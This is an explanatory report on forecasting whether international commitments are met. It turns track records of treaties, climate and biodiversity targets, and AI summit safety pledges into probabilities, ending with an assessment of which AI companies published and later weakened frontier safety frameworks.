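Goals can also do harm. Jolly lists development researchers' complaints that officials falsify statistics to avoid admitting failure, schools chase enrolment at the expense of teaching, and unrealistic targets breed cynicism. He accepts that some of this has happened, but thinks the remedy is to set better goals rather than abandon them.

### What treaties and distant goals change

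Treaties are easier to study than world goals because some countries join and others do not. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies of treaties' effects and combines the results of the 82 with stronger designs. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security, maritime matters and humanitarian issues mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement showed potential to improve results, which supports Downs and colleagues.

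Trade talks have one of the worst records for finishing on time, yet trade treaties have the clearest effects once they exist. So a forecast of when governments will agree on a text is little help in predicting how much the text will achieve.

The review is limited because comparing members with non-members will miss the effect of a treaty that nearly every country joins, or one that also changes how non-members behave. Scholars have also measured the effects of only a small number of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

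Summit targets usually lack a treaty's legal force. The closest test of such promises is Benveniste and colleagues' study of "aspirational goals" in environmental agreements. They counted a goal only if it was specific, clearly more ambitious than existing policy and not legally binding. They searched 696 agreements on 73 issues, then narrowed the list.

| Step | Agreements left |
|---|---|
| All environmental agreements | 696 |
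| Contain a challenging objective | 371 |
| The objective is also specific and ambitious enough | 204 |
| No binding technical target serves the same end | 93 |

The 93 agreements fell into 18 groups by problem. Benveniste and colleagues set aside the small, local groups, which left eight: climate change before Paris, ozone, acid rain, shipping pollution, sea fisheries, South-East Asian haze, desertification and plant pests. In five of these, they found no costly change of policy after governments adopted the goal. Indonesia, the main source of the haze, did not ratify the 2002 agreement against it until 2014.

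For the other three goals, they reconstructed the sequence of events and checked it against six ways a goal might work, such as sharing scientific knowledge or giving campaigners something to demand. The shipping goal seems to have played no part, because negotiators argued almost entirely about equipment. The acid rain goal had at most a marginal effect, and only in Britain. The evidence of an effect is strongest for the ozone goal. In December 1987 the British government was still leading opposition to a target for ending the use of CFCs. By March 1989 it was hosting a conference where governments agreed that a ban should be the "ultimate objective", the phrase used in the treaty's preamble.

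Between those dates, however, an expert panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning faster than models predicted, and campaigners organised a boycott of spray cans. Benveniste and colleagues could not separate the effect of the goal from that of the science. They conclude that a goal may have mattered in two of the eight cases, and only by encouraging a coalition that was already large.

Their result may not fully apply to summit targets, because none of the eight goals has a date and only the climate goal, to keep warming below 2°C, has a number. Officials cannot measurably fall behind on a goal like "combat desertification". A numerical target with a deadline might work better, or its failure might just be easier to see.

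The Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal is closer to a real target. Using UN figures from 2023, Benveniste and colleagues calculate that existing policies would put 2030 emissions about 10 billion tonnes below the level that was projected in 2010, and that meeting 1.5°C would take roughly another 20 billion tonnes of cuts. When governments adopted the goal, they asked for a scientific report on 1.5°C. A wave of youth protests and net-zero pledges followed its publication in 2018. This suggests the goal had some influence, but climate policies had other causes too, including cheaper solar power.

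A laboratory experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg helps explain the gap between pledges and policies. Groups of players announced how much they would contribute to a common fund, then reviewed each other's pledges. The review raised pledges more than it raised contributions. It had some indirect effect on contributions, since players who pledged more also tended to give more.

### Agreement in the last seconds

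In experiments, bargainers also often settle just before a deadline. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, had pairs of volunteers negotiate anonymously by computer over how to divide a set of lottery tickets, which determined each player's chance of winning a cash prize. Each pair had several minutes, and players who failed to agree in time got nothing. Across four experiments with different prizes and information, roughly four in ten agreements came in the last 30 seconds. Changing the prizes altered the terms of the deals much more than their timing.

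Waiting makes sense in this game because delay carries no penalty until time runs out, and a player who concedes early gives up the chance that the other will concede first. But some pairs waited too long and lost everything.

Moore (2004), in *Myopic Prediction, Self-Destructive Secrecy, and the Unexpected Benefits of Revealing Final Deadlines in Negotiation*, studied negotiations in which one bargainer had a private time limit. Revealing the limit helped these bargainers, although they expected it to weaken their position. The other side was running out of time too, and it conceded faster once it knew. The American deadline of December 1993 probably worked similarly in the Uruguay Round, since every government knew about it.

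The timing of UN treaties resembles the laboratory result. Of the six UN negotiations since 2000 that met their first deadline, five did so in the deadline month or the month before. Organisers usually schedule the last session just before the deadline, which would produce some clustering near the deadline even without brinkmanship. National climate plans also arrived in a rush before the September 2025 cut-off for the UN's report.

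The experiments cannot show whether a deadline makes agreement more likely, because every pair had one. Diplomacy also differs from the game in ways that matter for a forecast. Two volunteers can settle with one click, while a WTO text needs the consent of 166 members, some of whose ministers have already left. Most importantly, the laboratory deadline is final, whereas Doha negotiators who missed one could expect another. They lost little by holding out, and the last-minute concessions never came. A forecaster watching stalled talks a week before a deadline should find out what the parties would lose by missing it. The lack of agreement is a bad sign if they would lose little, but if the loss would be large and immediate, it may mean only that nobody wants to move first.

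## How does a track record become a probability?

A forecaster can turn a count of past promises into a probability in five steps: state the exact event, choose a reference class, count the successes, allow for a small sample, and adjust for known differences. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the class and noticing when many cases are so closely linked that they should count as one. Of the 34 countries that made emissions pledges at Copenhagen, 15 fully met them, which suggests a 44 per cent chance that a similar pledge will be fully met. But if the countries' results were moderately correlated, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 85 per cent.

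### Asking how such projects usually end

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed that planners usually forecast by thinking through their own project. A building opens on time only if no supplier is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If a plan has ten independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to go well, the chance that they all go well is only about 60 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking instead how long similar projects usually take.

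Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned this advice into a method for transport planners called reference class forecasting. The planner finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story of Kahneman's about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

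### Does it improve forecasts?

Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. The best experimental evidence since then comes from forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to a course lasting under an hour, then had them give probabilities for political and economic events. The trained group's forecasts were 6 to 12 per cent more accurate, depending on the year.

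The tournaments measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that was certain and wrong. A forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

The course taught several techniques, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reference classes. In its last year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick the techniques they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on reference classes had much better (lower) scores than the average for all labelled forecasts, 0.17 against 0.42 after adjusting for question difficulty. This may be because more careful forecasters used reference classes more often.

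The largest practical test of reference class forecasting is in Britain, where the government has required it for big transport projects since 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that 39 projects approved after the change cost 5 per cent more than budgeted on average, against 38 per cent in an earlier study of 50 large public projects. Planners had set budgets they expected to stay within half the time, and 62 per cent of the projects did. In the United States, which had not adopted the method, planners aimed for a 70 per cent chance of staying within budget, and 53 per cent of 68 projects did.

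The American shortfall is too large to be luck, but the British surplus may well be, since a fair coin gives at least 24 heads in 39 tosses about one time in ten. Park also left out cancelled projects, and the earlier British study covered more than transport. Individual British projects still ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over, a wider spread than among the American projects. The method seems to have corrected the average error but not made individual forecasts precise, and a summit forecaster should expect the same.

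### State the event, then count

A forecast's probability depends on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *Will at least 10 countries ratify a new international treaty on pandemic* (2022), a question on a public forecasting site, was about ratification before 2025, but World Health Organization members had promised only to agree a text by May 2024. Someone could have thought that text quite likely to arrive on time and still have given ten ratifications almost no chance, because governments usually take years to ratify a treaty. A usable question states who made the promise, the result, the date and the source that will be used to judge the outcome.

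The count of successes has to follow the same wording. For the Copenhagen pledges, 15 countries succeeded if emissions from imports are included, and 22 if only domestic emissions are. *Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets*, the original study, confirms in its abstract that the seven "halfway" countries met their domestic targets.

Giving the seven countries half a point each would make 18.5 successes, or 54 per cent. That is a reasonable average grade but not a probability, because a country either passes or fails a yes-or-no test. A forecaster who cares about partial delivery should ask a second question, such as whether a country will deliver at least half of its promised cut, and count the successes again.

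### Adding imaginary cases

A raw success rate is unreliable when there are few cases. If the only comparable promise failed, the raw rate is 0 per cent, but nobody should conclude that the next one is certain to fail. The usual remedy is this formula:

Estimate = (successes + a) / (cases + a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures that represent what the forecaster believed before counting. Setting both to 1 treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the start. One failure in one case then gives 1/3, or 33 per cent. For the Copenhagen pledges, the result is (15 + 1) / (34 + 2) = 16/36, or 44 per cent, which is almost the raw rate because two imaginary cases have little effect on 34 real ones. The looser count of 22 successes gives 23/36, or 64 per cent.

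A forecaster who already has evidence about success rates can use other values of a and b. If promises in other fields succeed about one time in five, and the forecaster wants that rate to count as much as five cases, then a is 1 and b is 4. With these values, the Copenhagen estimate falls only to 41 per cent. The choice matters more if the EU counts as one pledger, which leaves two successes in seven. The estimate is then 33 per cent with a = b = 1, and 25 per cent with a = 1 and b = 4.

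### Countries that share a fate

With a = b = 1, the 34 Copenhagen pledges give a 95 per cent interval of 29 to 61 per cent. If the formula's assumptions hold, the underlying success rate has a 95 per cent chance of lying in this range. But the formula assumes that each country's result is independent of the others, which is plainly false because all 34 faced the same world economy and the same pandemic in 2020.

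The successful countries in Vatican News' *Study reveals global shortfall in 2020 CO2 emissions targets* (2024) also cluster. Fourteen of the 15 were in the EU when they made their pledges or joined soon afterwards, and the other was the United States. Half of the 28 EU countries succeeded, compared with one of the six others.

A correlation between the results measures how far they move together. Suppose it is 0.3, an assumption chosen to show the effect. If each country has a 44 per cent chance, then learning that one succeeded raises the chance for any other to about 61 per cent, and learning that one failed lowers it to about 31. The number of independent cases that would carry the same information is:

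Cases / (1 + (cases − 1) × correlation) = 34 / (1 + 33 × 0.3) = 3.1

To apply the correction, the forecaster divides the successes and failures by the same number, so that 15 successes in 34 become about 1.4 in 3.1, and then uses the earlier formula.

| Correlation between countries | Equivalent independent cases | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 44% | 29–61% |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 45% | 17–75% |
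| 0.3 | 3.1 | 46% | 10–85% |

The estimate barely changes, but the interval becomes more than twice as wide. Adding countries would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.3 even a thousand of them would provide no more information than 3.3 independent cases. Evidence from a second summit in a different decade would help far more. The wide interval applies to a pledge made at some other summit, but a forecaster predicting a 35th country's result for 2020 could learn a good deal from the 34 that shared its circumstances.

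The correction can also change the estimate itself when there are few successes. Governments fully met none of the 20 Aichi biodiversity targets. Treating the targets as independent gives an estimate of 1/22, or 5 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, they count as three independent cases and the estimate rises to 20 per cent. Counting them as a single failed package gives 33 per cent.

### Adjusting for what makes a case different

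In Kahneman and Tversky's own five-step procedure, the forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, works out its average, makes an intuitive guess from the details of the case at hand, judges how accurate such guesses tend to be, and moves the guess towards the average accordingly. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. Shown two manuscripts, the publisher can pick the better seller 80 per cent of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives an accuracy of 0.6, so the forecast should be 60 per cent of the way from the average to the guess: 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

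The same calculation works for delays. The 13 UN treaty negotiations opened since 2000 have run about 13 months late on average, including the delay so far in the unfinished plastics talks. Suppose a diplomat feels sure that new talks will end on time, but can tell which of two negotiations will finish sooner only 60 per cent of the time. The diplomat's accuracy is then 0.2, and the corrected forecast is that the talks will end about ten months late.

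A probability is easier to adjust for new evidence when it is written as odds. Six of those 13 negotiations met their first deadline, so the formula gives 7/15, or 47 per cent, which is odds of 7 to 8. If some feature of the new talks, such as an agreed draft a year before the end, were twice as common among negotiations that met their first deadline as among those that missed it, the odds would double to 14 to 8, or 64 per cent. The factor of two has to come from counting past cases. Two features that usually occur together, such as an agreed draft and a small number of disputed clauses, should not each double the odds.

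Large adjustments are rarely justified. Together, all the features that Rapson and Kirton measured explained only 7 to 8 per cent of the variation in G20 compliance grades. By Kahneman and Tversky's formula for intervals, information that weak should make a forecast's range only about 4 per cent narrower than the range for the whole class. People usually make their ranges much too narrow. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, the true value fell outside ranges meant to have a 98 per cent chance of containing it more than a quarter of the time.

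### How late, if late?

A delay curve shows the share of past cases delivered by each point after the deadline. Governments use such curves for building costs, and the British Department for Transport includes a workbook of them in *TAG*, its guidance on appraising projects. The table below applies the formula, with a = b = 1, to the 13 UN negotiations and to the 12 well-known trade promises whose original dates passed more than five years ago.

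| Delivered in full | UN treaty talks | Chance | Trade promises | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the deadline | 6 of 13 | 47% | 1 of 12 | 14% |
| Within one year after | 8 of 13 | 60% | 2 of 12 | 21% |
| Within two years after | 9 of 13 | 67% | 2 of 12 | 21% |
| Within five years after | 12 of 13 | 87% | 5 of 12 | 43% |

The plastics talks count as a failure in every row, although they could still produce a treaty by the end of 2029. If they do, the 87 per cent rises to 93 per cent. Leaving them out because they are unfinished would make treaty talks look faster than they are.

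Once a deadline has passed, a forecast should count only the cases that also missed their deadlines. Seven of the 13 UN negotiations missed their first date, and two of those finished within the following year. Adding one success and one failure to that record gives a chance of 3/9, or 33 per cent, of finishing in the first year after a missed deadline. Of the five that were still going after that year, one finished in the second, which gives 2/7, or 29 per cent, by the same method. Both figures suggest that late talks will probably not finish within the next year, despite the common assurance that they are nearly done.

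### Which class, and who remembers it?

In their publisher example, Kahneman and Tversky suggested choosing a class between a closely matched one with few cases and a broad one with loosely matched cases. They thought other books on the same topic might serve better than the author's own books or all hardback novels.

The plastics talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and the estimate of their chances depends on which past talks they are compared with. Governments met five of 11 replacement deadlines in UN treaty talks, for an estimate of 46 per cent, and one of nine in the world trade rounds, for an estimate of 18 per cent. The plastics talks belong with the UN treaty talks by subject and setting, but large producers are blocking a text that needs consensus, which is how the trade rounds got stuck. Pooling the two groups gives six of 20, for an estimate of 32 per cent, which is a sensible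 starting point as long as the forecaster also reports the other two estimates. The choice of group does not matter if a decision would be the same at 18 per cent as at 46.

Memory is a poor way to find cases. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people judging how predictable something is tend to recall surprises and other memorable examples. Most people who follow treaty talks would think of Doha and Copenhagen before the 2010 agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, which was reached in the month it was due. If a forecaster has only a list of famous cases, like the 14 trade promises, the success rate in that list is probably too low.

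Lists that promisers compile themselves tend to leave out abandoned promises, which causes the opposite error. Writing the rule for inclusion before looking up any results protects against both errors.

### Forecasts that people made in public

Few people have published probabilities for summit outcomes that others could check. Two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, combine many users' forecasts into one probability. The table shows scores for their final forecasts on three questions about treaties. The first is Good Judgment Open's *Will the 26th UN Climate Change Conference of the Parties (COP26) announce* (2021), on whether governments would finish the rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement.

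| Question | Forecasters | Final forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris rules finished at the 2021 Glasgow conference | 111 | 20% | Yes | 1.28 |
| Ten ratifications of a pandemic treaty before 2025 | 174 | 0.2% | No | Below 0.001 |
| American notice to leave the Paris Agreement | 45 | 98% | Yes, January 2025 | Below 0.001 |

The two good scores show little skill, because the answers were close to obvious by the time the questions closed. By December 2024 there was no pandemic text to ratify, and Good Judgment Open's users began to favour an American exit only that month, after Donald Trump had won the election.

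Governments had adopted most of the rules in 2018, and the rest were overdue by the Glasgow summit in 2021. UN treaty talks have met 46 per cent of their replacement deadlines. That rate would have been a better starting point for the Glasgow forecast than the crowd's 20 per cent, although some of those deadlines fell after 2021. The outcome does not prove the crowd wrong, since events with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. Only a long series of such forecasts could show whether the crowd is too pessimistic about summits.

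Researchers have also forecast what a treaty would contain. Before the 2015 Paris conference, Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published predictions on 13 disputed issues, which they compared with the final text in *Predicting Paris* (2016). The predictions came from two computer models of bargaining and a survey of 38 experts, a quarter of them government negotiators. The experts' combined prediction was significantly more accurate than their individual ones, and the two models were about as accurate as each other. Before the 2009 Copenhagen conference, one of the models had correctly identified two issues that would block a full agreement.

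The details of the Paris agreement were harder to predict. According to Climate Home News, a game-theory model predicted that the text would aim to cut emissions by somewhat less than 70 per cent from 2010 levels by 2050, but the agreement has no such number. In the expert survey, 29 per cent expected a 2050 goal expressed only in words, which was closer to the outcome.

### The 2030 test

Governments have more than 250 international commitments to deliver by 2030, according to the *Register of Trackers for 2030 International Commitments* from the conservation charity WWF, which lists who is monitoring them. These include the Sustainable Development Goals, the current biodiversity targets and the 2023 climate conference's goals. WWF says most are off track. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* reports a similar finding from a 2026 UN review of national biodiversity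 efforts.

The register also updates some older verdicts on whether targets were met. Protected areas covered 10.01 per cent of the sea in July 2026, so governments met their 2020 target of 10 per cent about six years late. Deforestation in 2025 was 17 per cent below its 2018–2020 level, but 70 per cent above the rate needed to end it by 2030.

We can forecast the whole set from three earlier counts. Governments met two of 42 UN development goals by their deadlines, five of 15 Millennium targets, and three of 26 shared climate and nature targets. Altogether, they met ten of 83. With a = b = 1 the estimate is 13 per cent, which implies that about 30 of the 250 commitments will be fully met on time. This is close to the UN's assessment that 15 per cent of the Sustainable Development targets it could measure are on track or met.

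This forecast will have a score by early in the next decade, but its 250 results will carry much less information than 250 independent ones would. If the correlation between them is 0.3, they will be worth about three independent cases, and if it is 0.1, about ten. The true correlation may be lower, because the commitments range from fisheries to schooling, but a single recession or war before 2030 would affect most of them. Some commitments also duplicate others. WWF's register lists the goal of restoring 350 million hectares of degraded land under four separate initiatives, so one failure could be counted four times.

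## What have AI summits promised, and what was delivered?

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Nine of them (56 per cent) published a finished framework on time. If the four companies that signed later are included, the on-time rate is 50 or 55 per cent. But only six of the 20 companies included the risk thresholds and promises to stop that the Seoul text called for, and by mid-2026 four of those six had weakened their promises to stop.

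### The scientific report, the institutes and model testing

Governments mostly signed statements of shared intentions at Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul, Paris and New Delhi (February 2026). Apart from the companies' frameworks, five promises are specific enough to check, and two of those had a deadline.

| Summit | Promise | Due | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | An international scientific report on advanced AI | The French summit | Full report on 29 January 2025 | Met on time |
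| Bletchley | Government institutes to test AI | No date | Britain and the United States each set one up | Met |
| Bletchley | Developers let the British institute test models before release | No date | One of four had done so by April 2024 | Partly met at that point |
| Seoul | A network of these institutes | No date | First meeting in November 2024 | Met |
| Seoul | Proposals for shared risk thresholds | The French summit | No agreed thresholds | Not met |

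At Bletchley, governments agreed to back a report on what research shows about the abilities and risks of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His team published an interim version in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The full report was due at the French summit, and *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* gave the expected date of that summit as November 2024. France held it in February 2025, and the report came out 12 days before it opened, according to *AI Governance Shifts as Nations Address Safety and Oversight*. The team met its deadline partly because the summit was delayed, and the report came out about two months after the month first expected. A second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit.

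This promise was easy to keep because governments only had to pay for a small staff and nominate experts, and no country could block the text, since the scientists had the final say over it.

Progress on model testing was slower. Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute examine new models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly. The agreement set no start date, so the three had not missed a deadline. Access improved later that year, and in November and December British and American testers published results for one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model that they had examined before release.

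At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, the law firm Freshfields reported in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still exist, so governments kept the promise, but nobody had set a minimum amount of testing.

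Governments failed to deliver shared risk thresholds. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on 22 May 2024, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the statement as the first agreement to develop common thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Ministers were to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, observed that speakers in Paris emphasised AI's benefits over its risks. Signatories could argue that the Seoul statement promised only joint work on proposals, much as WTO members could argue that they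 had promised only to discuss dispute settlement.

The table has no entries from the Paris or New Delhi summits. The largest sums announced in Paris were about €109 billion of investment in France and €200 billion that the European Commission hoped to mobilise, and neither has a deadline that has passed. The New Delhi declaration set no numbers or dates.

### What the companies signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. "Frontier AI" meant general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents.

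The text has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four matter most. Companies agreed to assess the risks of their models before releasing them and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". They would explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining paragraphs cover research, internal responsibilities, public reporting and the role of outsiders.

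One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If tests show that a model has reached this level, Anthropic has to apply stronger security and stricter controls on use.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit showing how it had done all this. This is an action pledge, the kind of promise that governments keep most often in other fields. The companies had almost nine months, and several had already done the work.

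The text also allowed companies to withhold commercially sensitive information. Their approaches to all eight paragraphs could "evolve in the future", provided that they explained the changes in public.

### Who published in time

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table below follows that list and adds when each company first published its policy. The summit opened on 10 February 2025.

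| Company | Signed | Framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | Met on time |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | Met on time |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2024 | Met on time |
| Naver | May 2024 | 2024 | Met on time |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met on time |
| G42 | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met on time |
| Cohere | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met on time |
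| Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met on time |
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met on time |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Met late |
| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of existing practices | Partly met |
| Samsung | May 2024 | Covers AI on its devices only | Partly met |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None by July 2026 | Not met |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None by July 2026 | Not met |
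| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | Not met |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | Not met |
| Magic | Later | 2024 | Met on time |
| Nvidia | Later | By March 2025 | On time or a few weeks late |
| 01.AI | Later | None by December 2025 | Not met |
| MiniMax | Later | None by December 2025 | Not met |

The on-time rate depends on the denominator and on whether a draft counts.

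| What counts as success | First 16 signatories | All 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework by the Paris summit | 9 (56%) | 10 or 11 (50% or 55%) |
| Finished framework or draft by the Paris summit | 10 (63%) | 11 or 12 (55% or 60%) |
| Finished framework by December 2025 | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |

The first 16 signatories are the better denominator for forecasting because they had the full period to deliver. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update to the official list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

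Both denominators make the promise look more effective than it was, because they include three companies that had already met it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul text drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Of the other 13 original signatories, six (46 per cent) published on time. Five of those six did so in the eight days up to the opening of the summit, the same last-minute rush as in treaty talks and climate filings.

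xAI published a draft for the summit and gave itself until 10 May 2025 to finish it. It missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, and published the final version on 20 August, about six months after the original deadline.

Companies that had published no framework by the spring of 2025 did not publish one afterwards. A copy of METR's list from about a month after the summit named six such companies, and METR still counted the same 12 published frameworks in December 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2026 that Z.ai still had no framework, and urged Mistral to publish one. Most late UN treaty talks, by contrast, eventually produced an agreement, whereas a company that ignored the AI deadline faced no further meeting at which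 it had to explain itself.

Some of the six have a possible excuse. Inflection AI had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, so it was hardly building frontier models. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the institute's approach penalises openly released models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The promise still applied to these companies, because it contains no exception for open models or for firms that change their business. But their excuses suggest that some of them signed without much intention of acting.

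Other counts are close to these. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of 20 signatories as failures, including all three Chinese ones, which in effect treats IBM and Samsung as having failed. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline, checking for every component of the pledge. It found that ten of the 16 companies had fallen short, including Meta, which had published on time. Its highest grade was a B−, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F.

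### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of the 12 published frameworks include each main element. The table shows the three elements closest to the core of the Seoul text, as of December 2025. The last column gives the overall score from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI.

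| Company | Risk thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
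| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Nine of the 12 frameworks have thresholds, but only six have all three elements. The companies behind those six all published on time, and make up 38 per cent of the original signatories and 30 per cent of all 20. These percentages are better estimates of how many companies delivered what they promised than the 56 per cent that published a document, although they still count only whether each element is present.

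Stelling and colleagues scored the wording of each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion was scored from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

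These percentages don't measure how much of their Seoul promise companies kept, since the Seoul text did not ask them to match the nuclear industry. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Still, the six companies with all three elements also have the six highest scores, with Amazon and Microsoft tied for sixth.

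Under the Seoul text, companies and outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to Bengio's report, likewise found that companies' thresholds are often implied by how they respond rather than based on measurable evidence of harm.

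Conditions attached to the promises weaken them further. Meta's framework limited its security measures for the most dangerous models to what was "commercially practicable". Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on other companies adopting similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps, including a pause in development.

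### Which promises companies weakened

xAI's case is the clearest, because both versions of its document are public. The February 2025 draft contained specific thresholds for what a model could do, and a commitment to let outside testers examine its safeguards. The final version in August dropped both, and in many places replaced "would" with "may". METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds because the final version has numerical limits, but these mainly concern how a model behaves, such as how often it gives dangerous answers.

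Between the two versions, in July 2025, xAI released Grok 4. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model's results on hacking tests exceeded the limits in the draft. xAI also released it without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The draft had never taken effect, so xAI did not break a rule in force, but it removed the limits soon after exceeding them, which shows how little they constrained it.

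Anthropic made the most important change. Its policy, first published in September 2023, had reached version 2.2 by May 2025, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic used this version to replace binding commitments of its own with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. One of the replaced commitments was to consider pausing development.

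Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with changes that other companies made without clear justification. On a literal reading, Anthropic may also have complied with the Seoul text. The clause that lets approaches evolve covers paragraphs one to eight, including the promise to stop in paragraph four. A company can therefore weaken the central promise without breaking the agreement, as long as it explains why. This is a serious flaw in the pledge, whether or not Anthropic's reasons were good.

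According to the institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have also weakened or voided their promises to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. They and Anthropic are four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three core elements. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

The companies' argument for these conditions has some merit. If one developer stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from developers that took fewer precautions, and the pause may achieve little. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support the option of a joint slowdown. But the Seoul signatories already knew about competition in May 2024, and none made its promise to stop conditional on what the others did.

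The institute's own grades come from seven outside reviewers, who used 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, the grades for the seven graded companies that had signed at Seoul were:

| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D | D+ |
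| xAI | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

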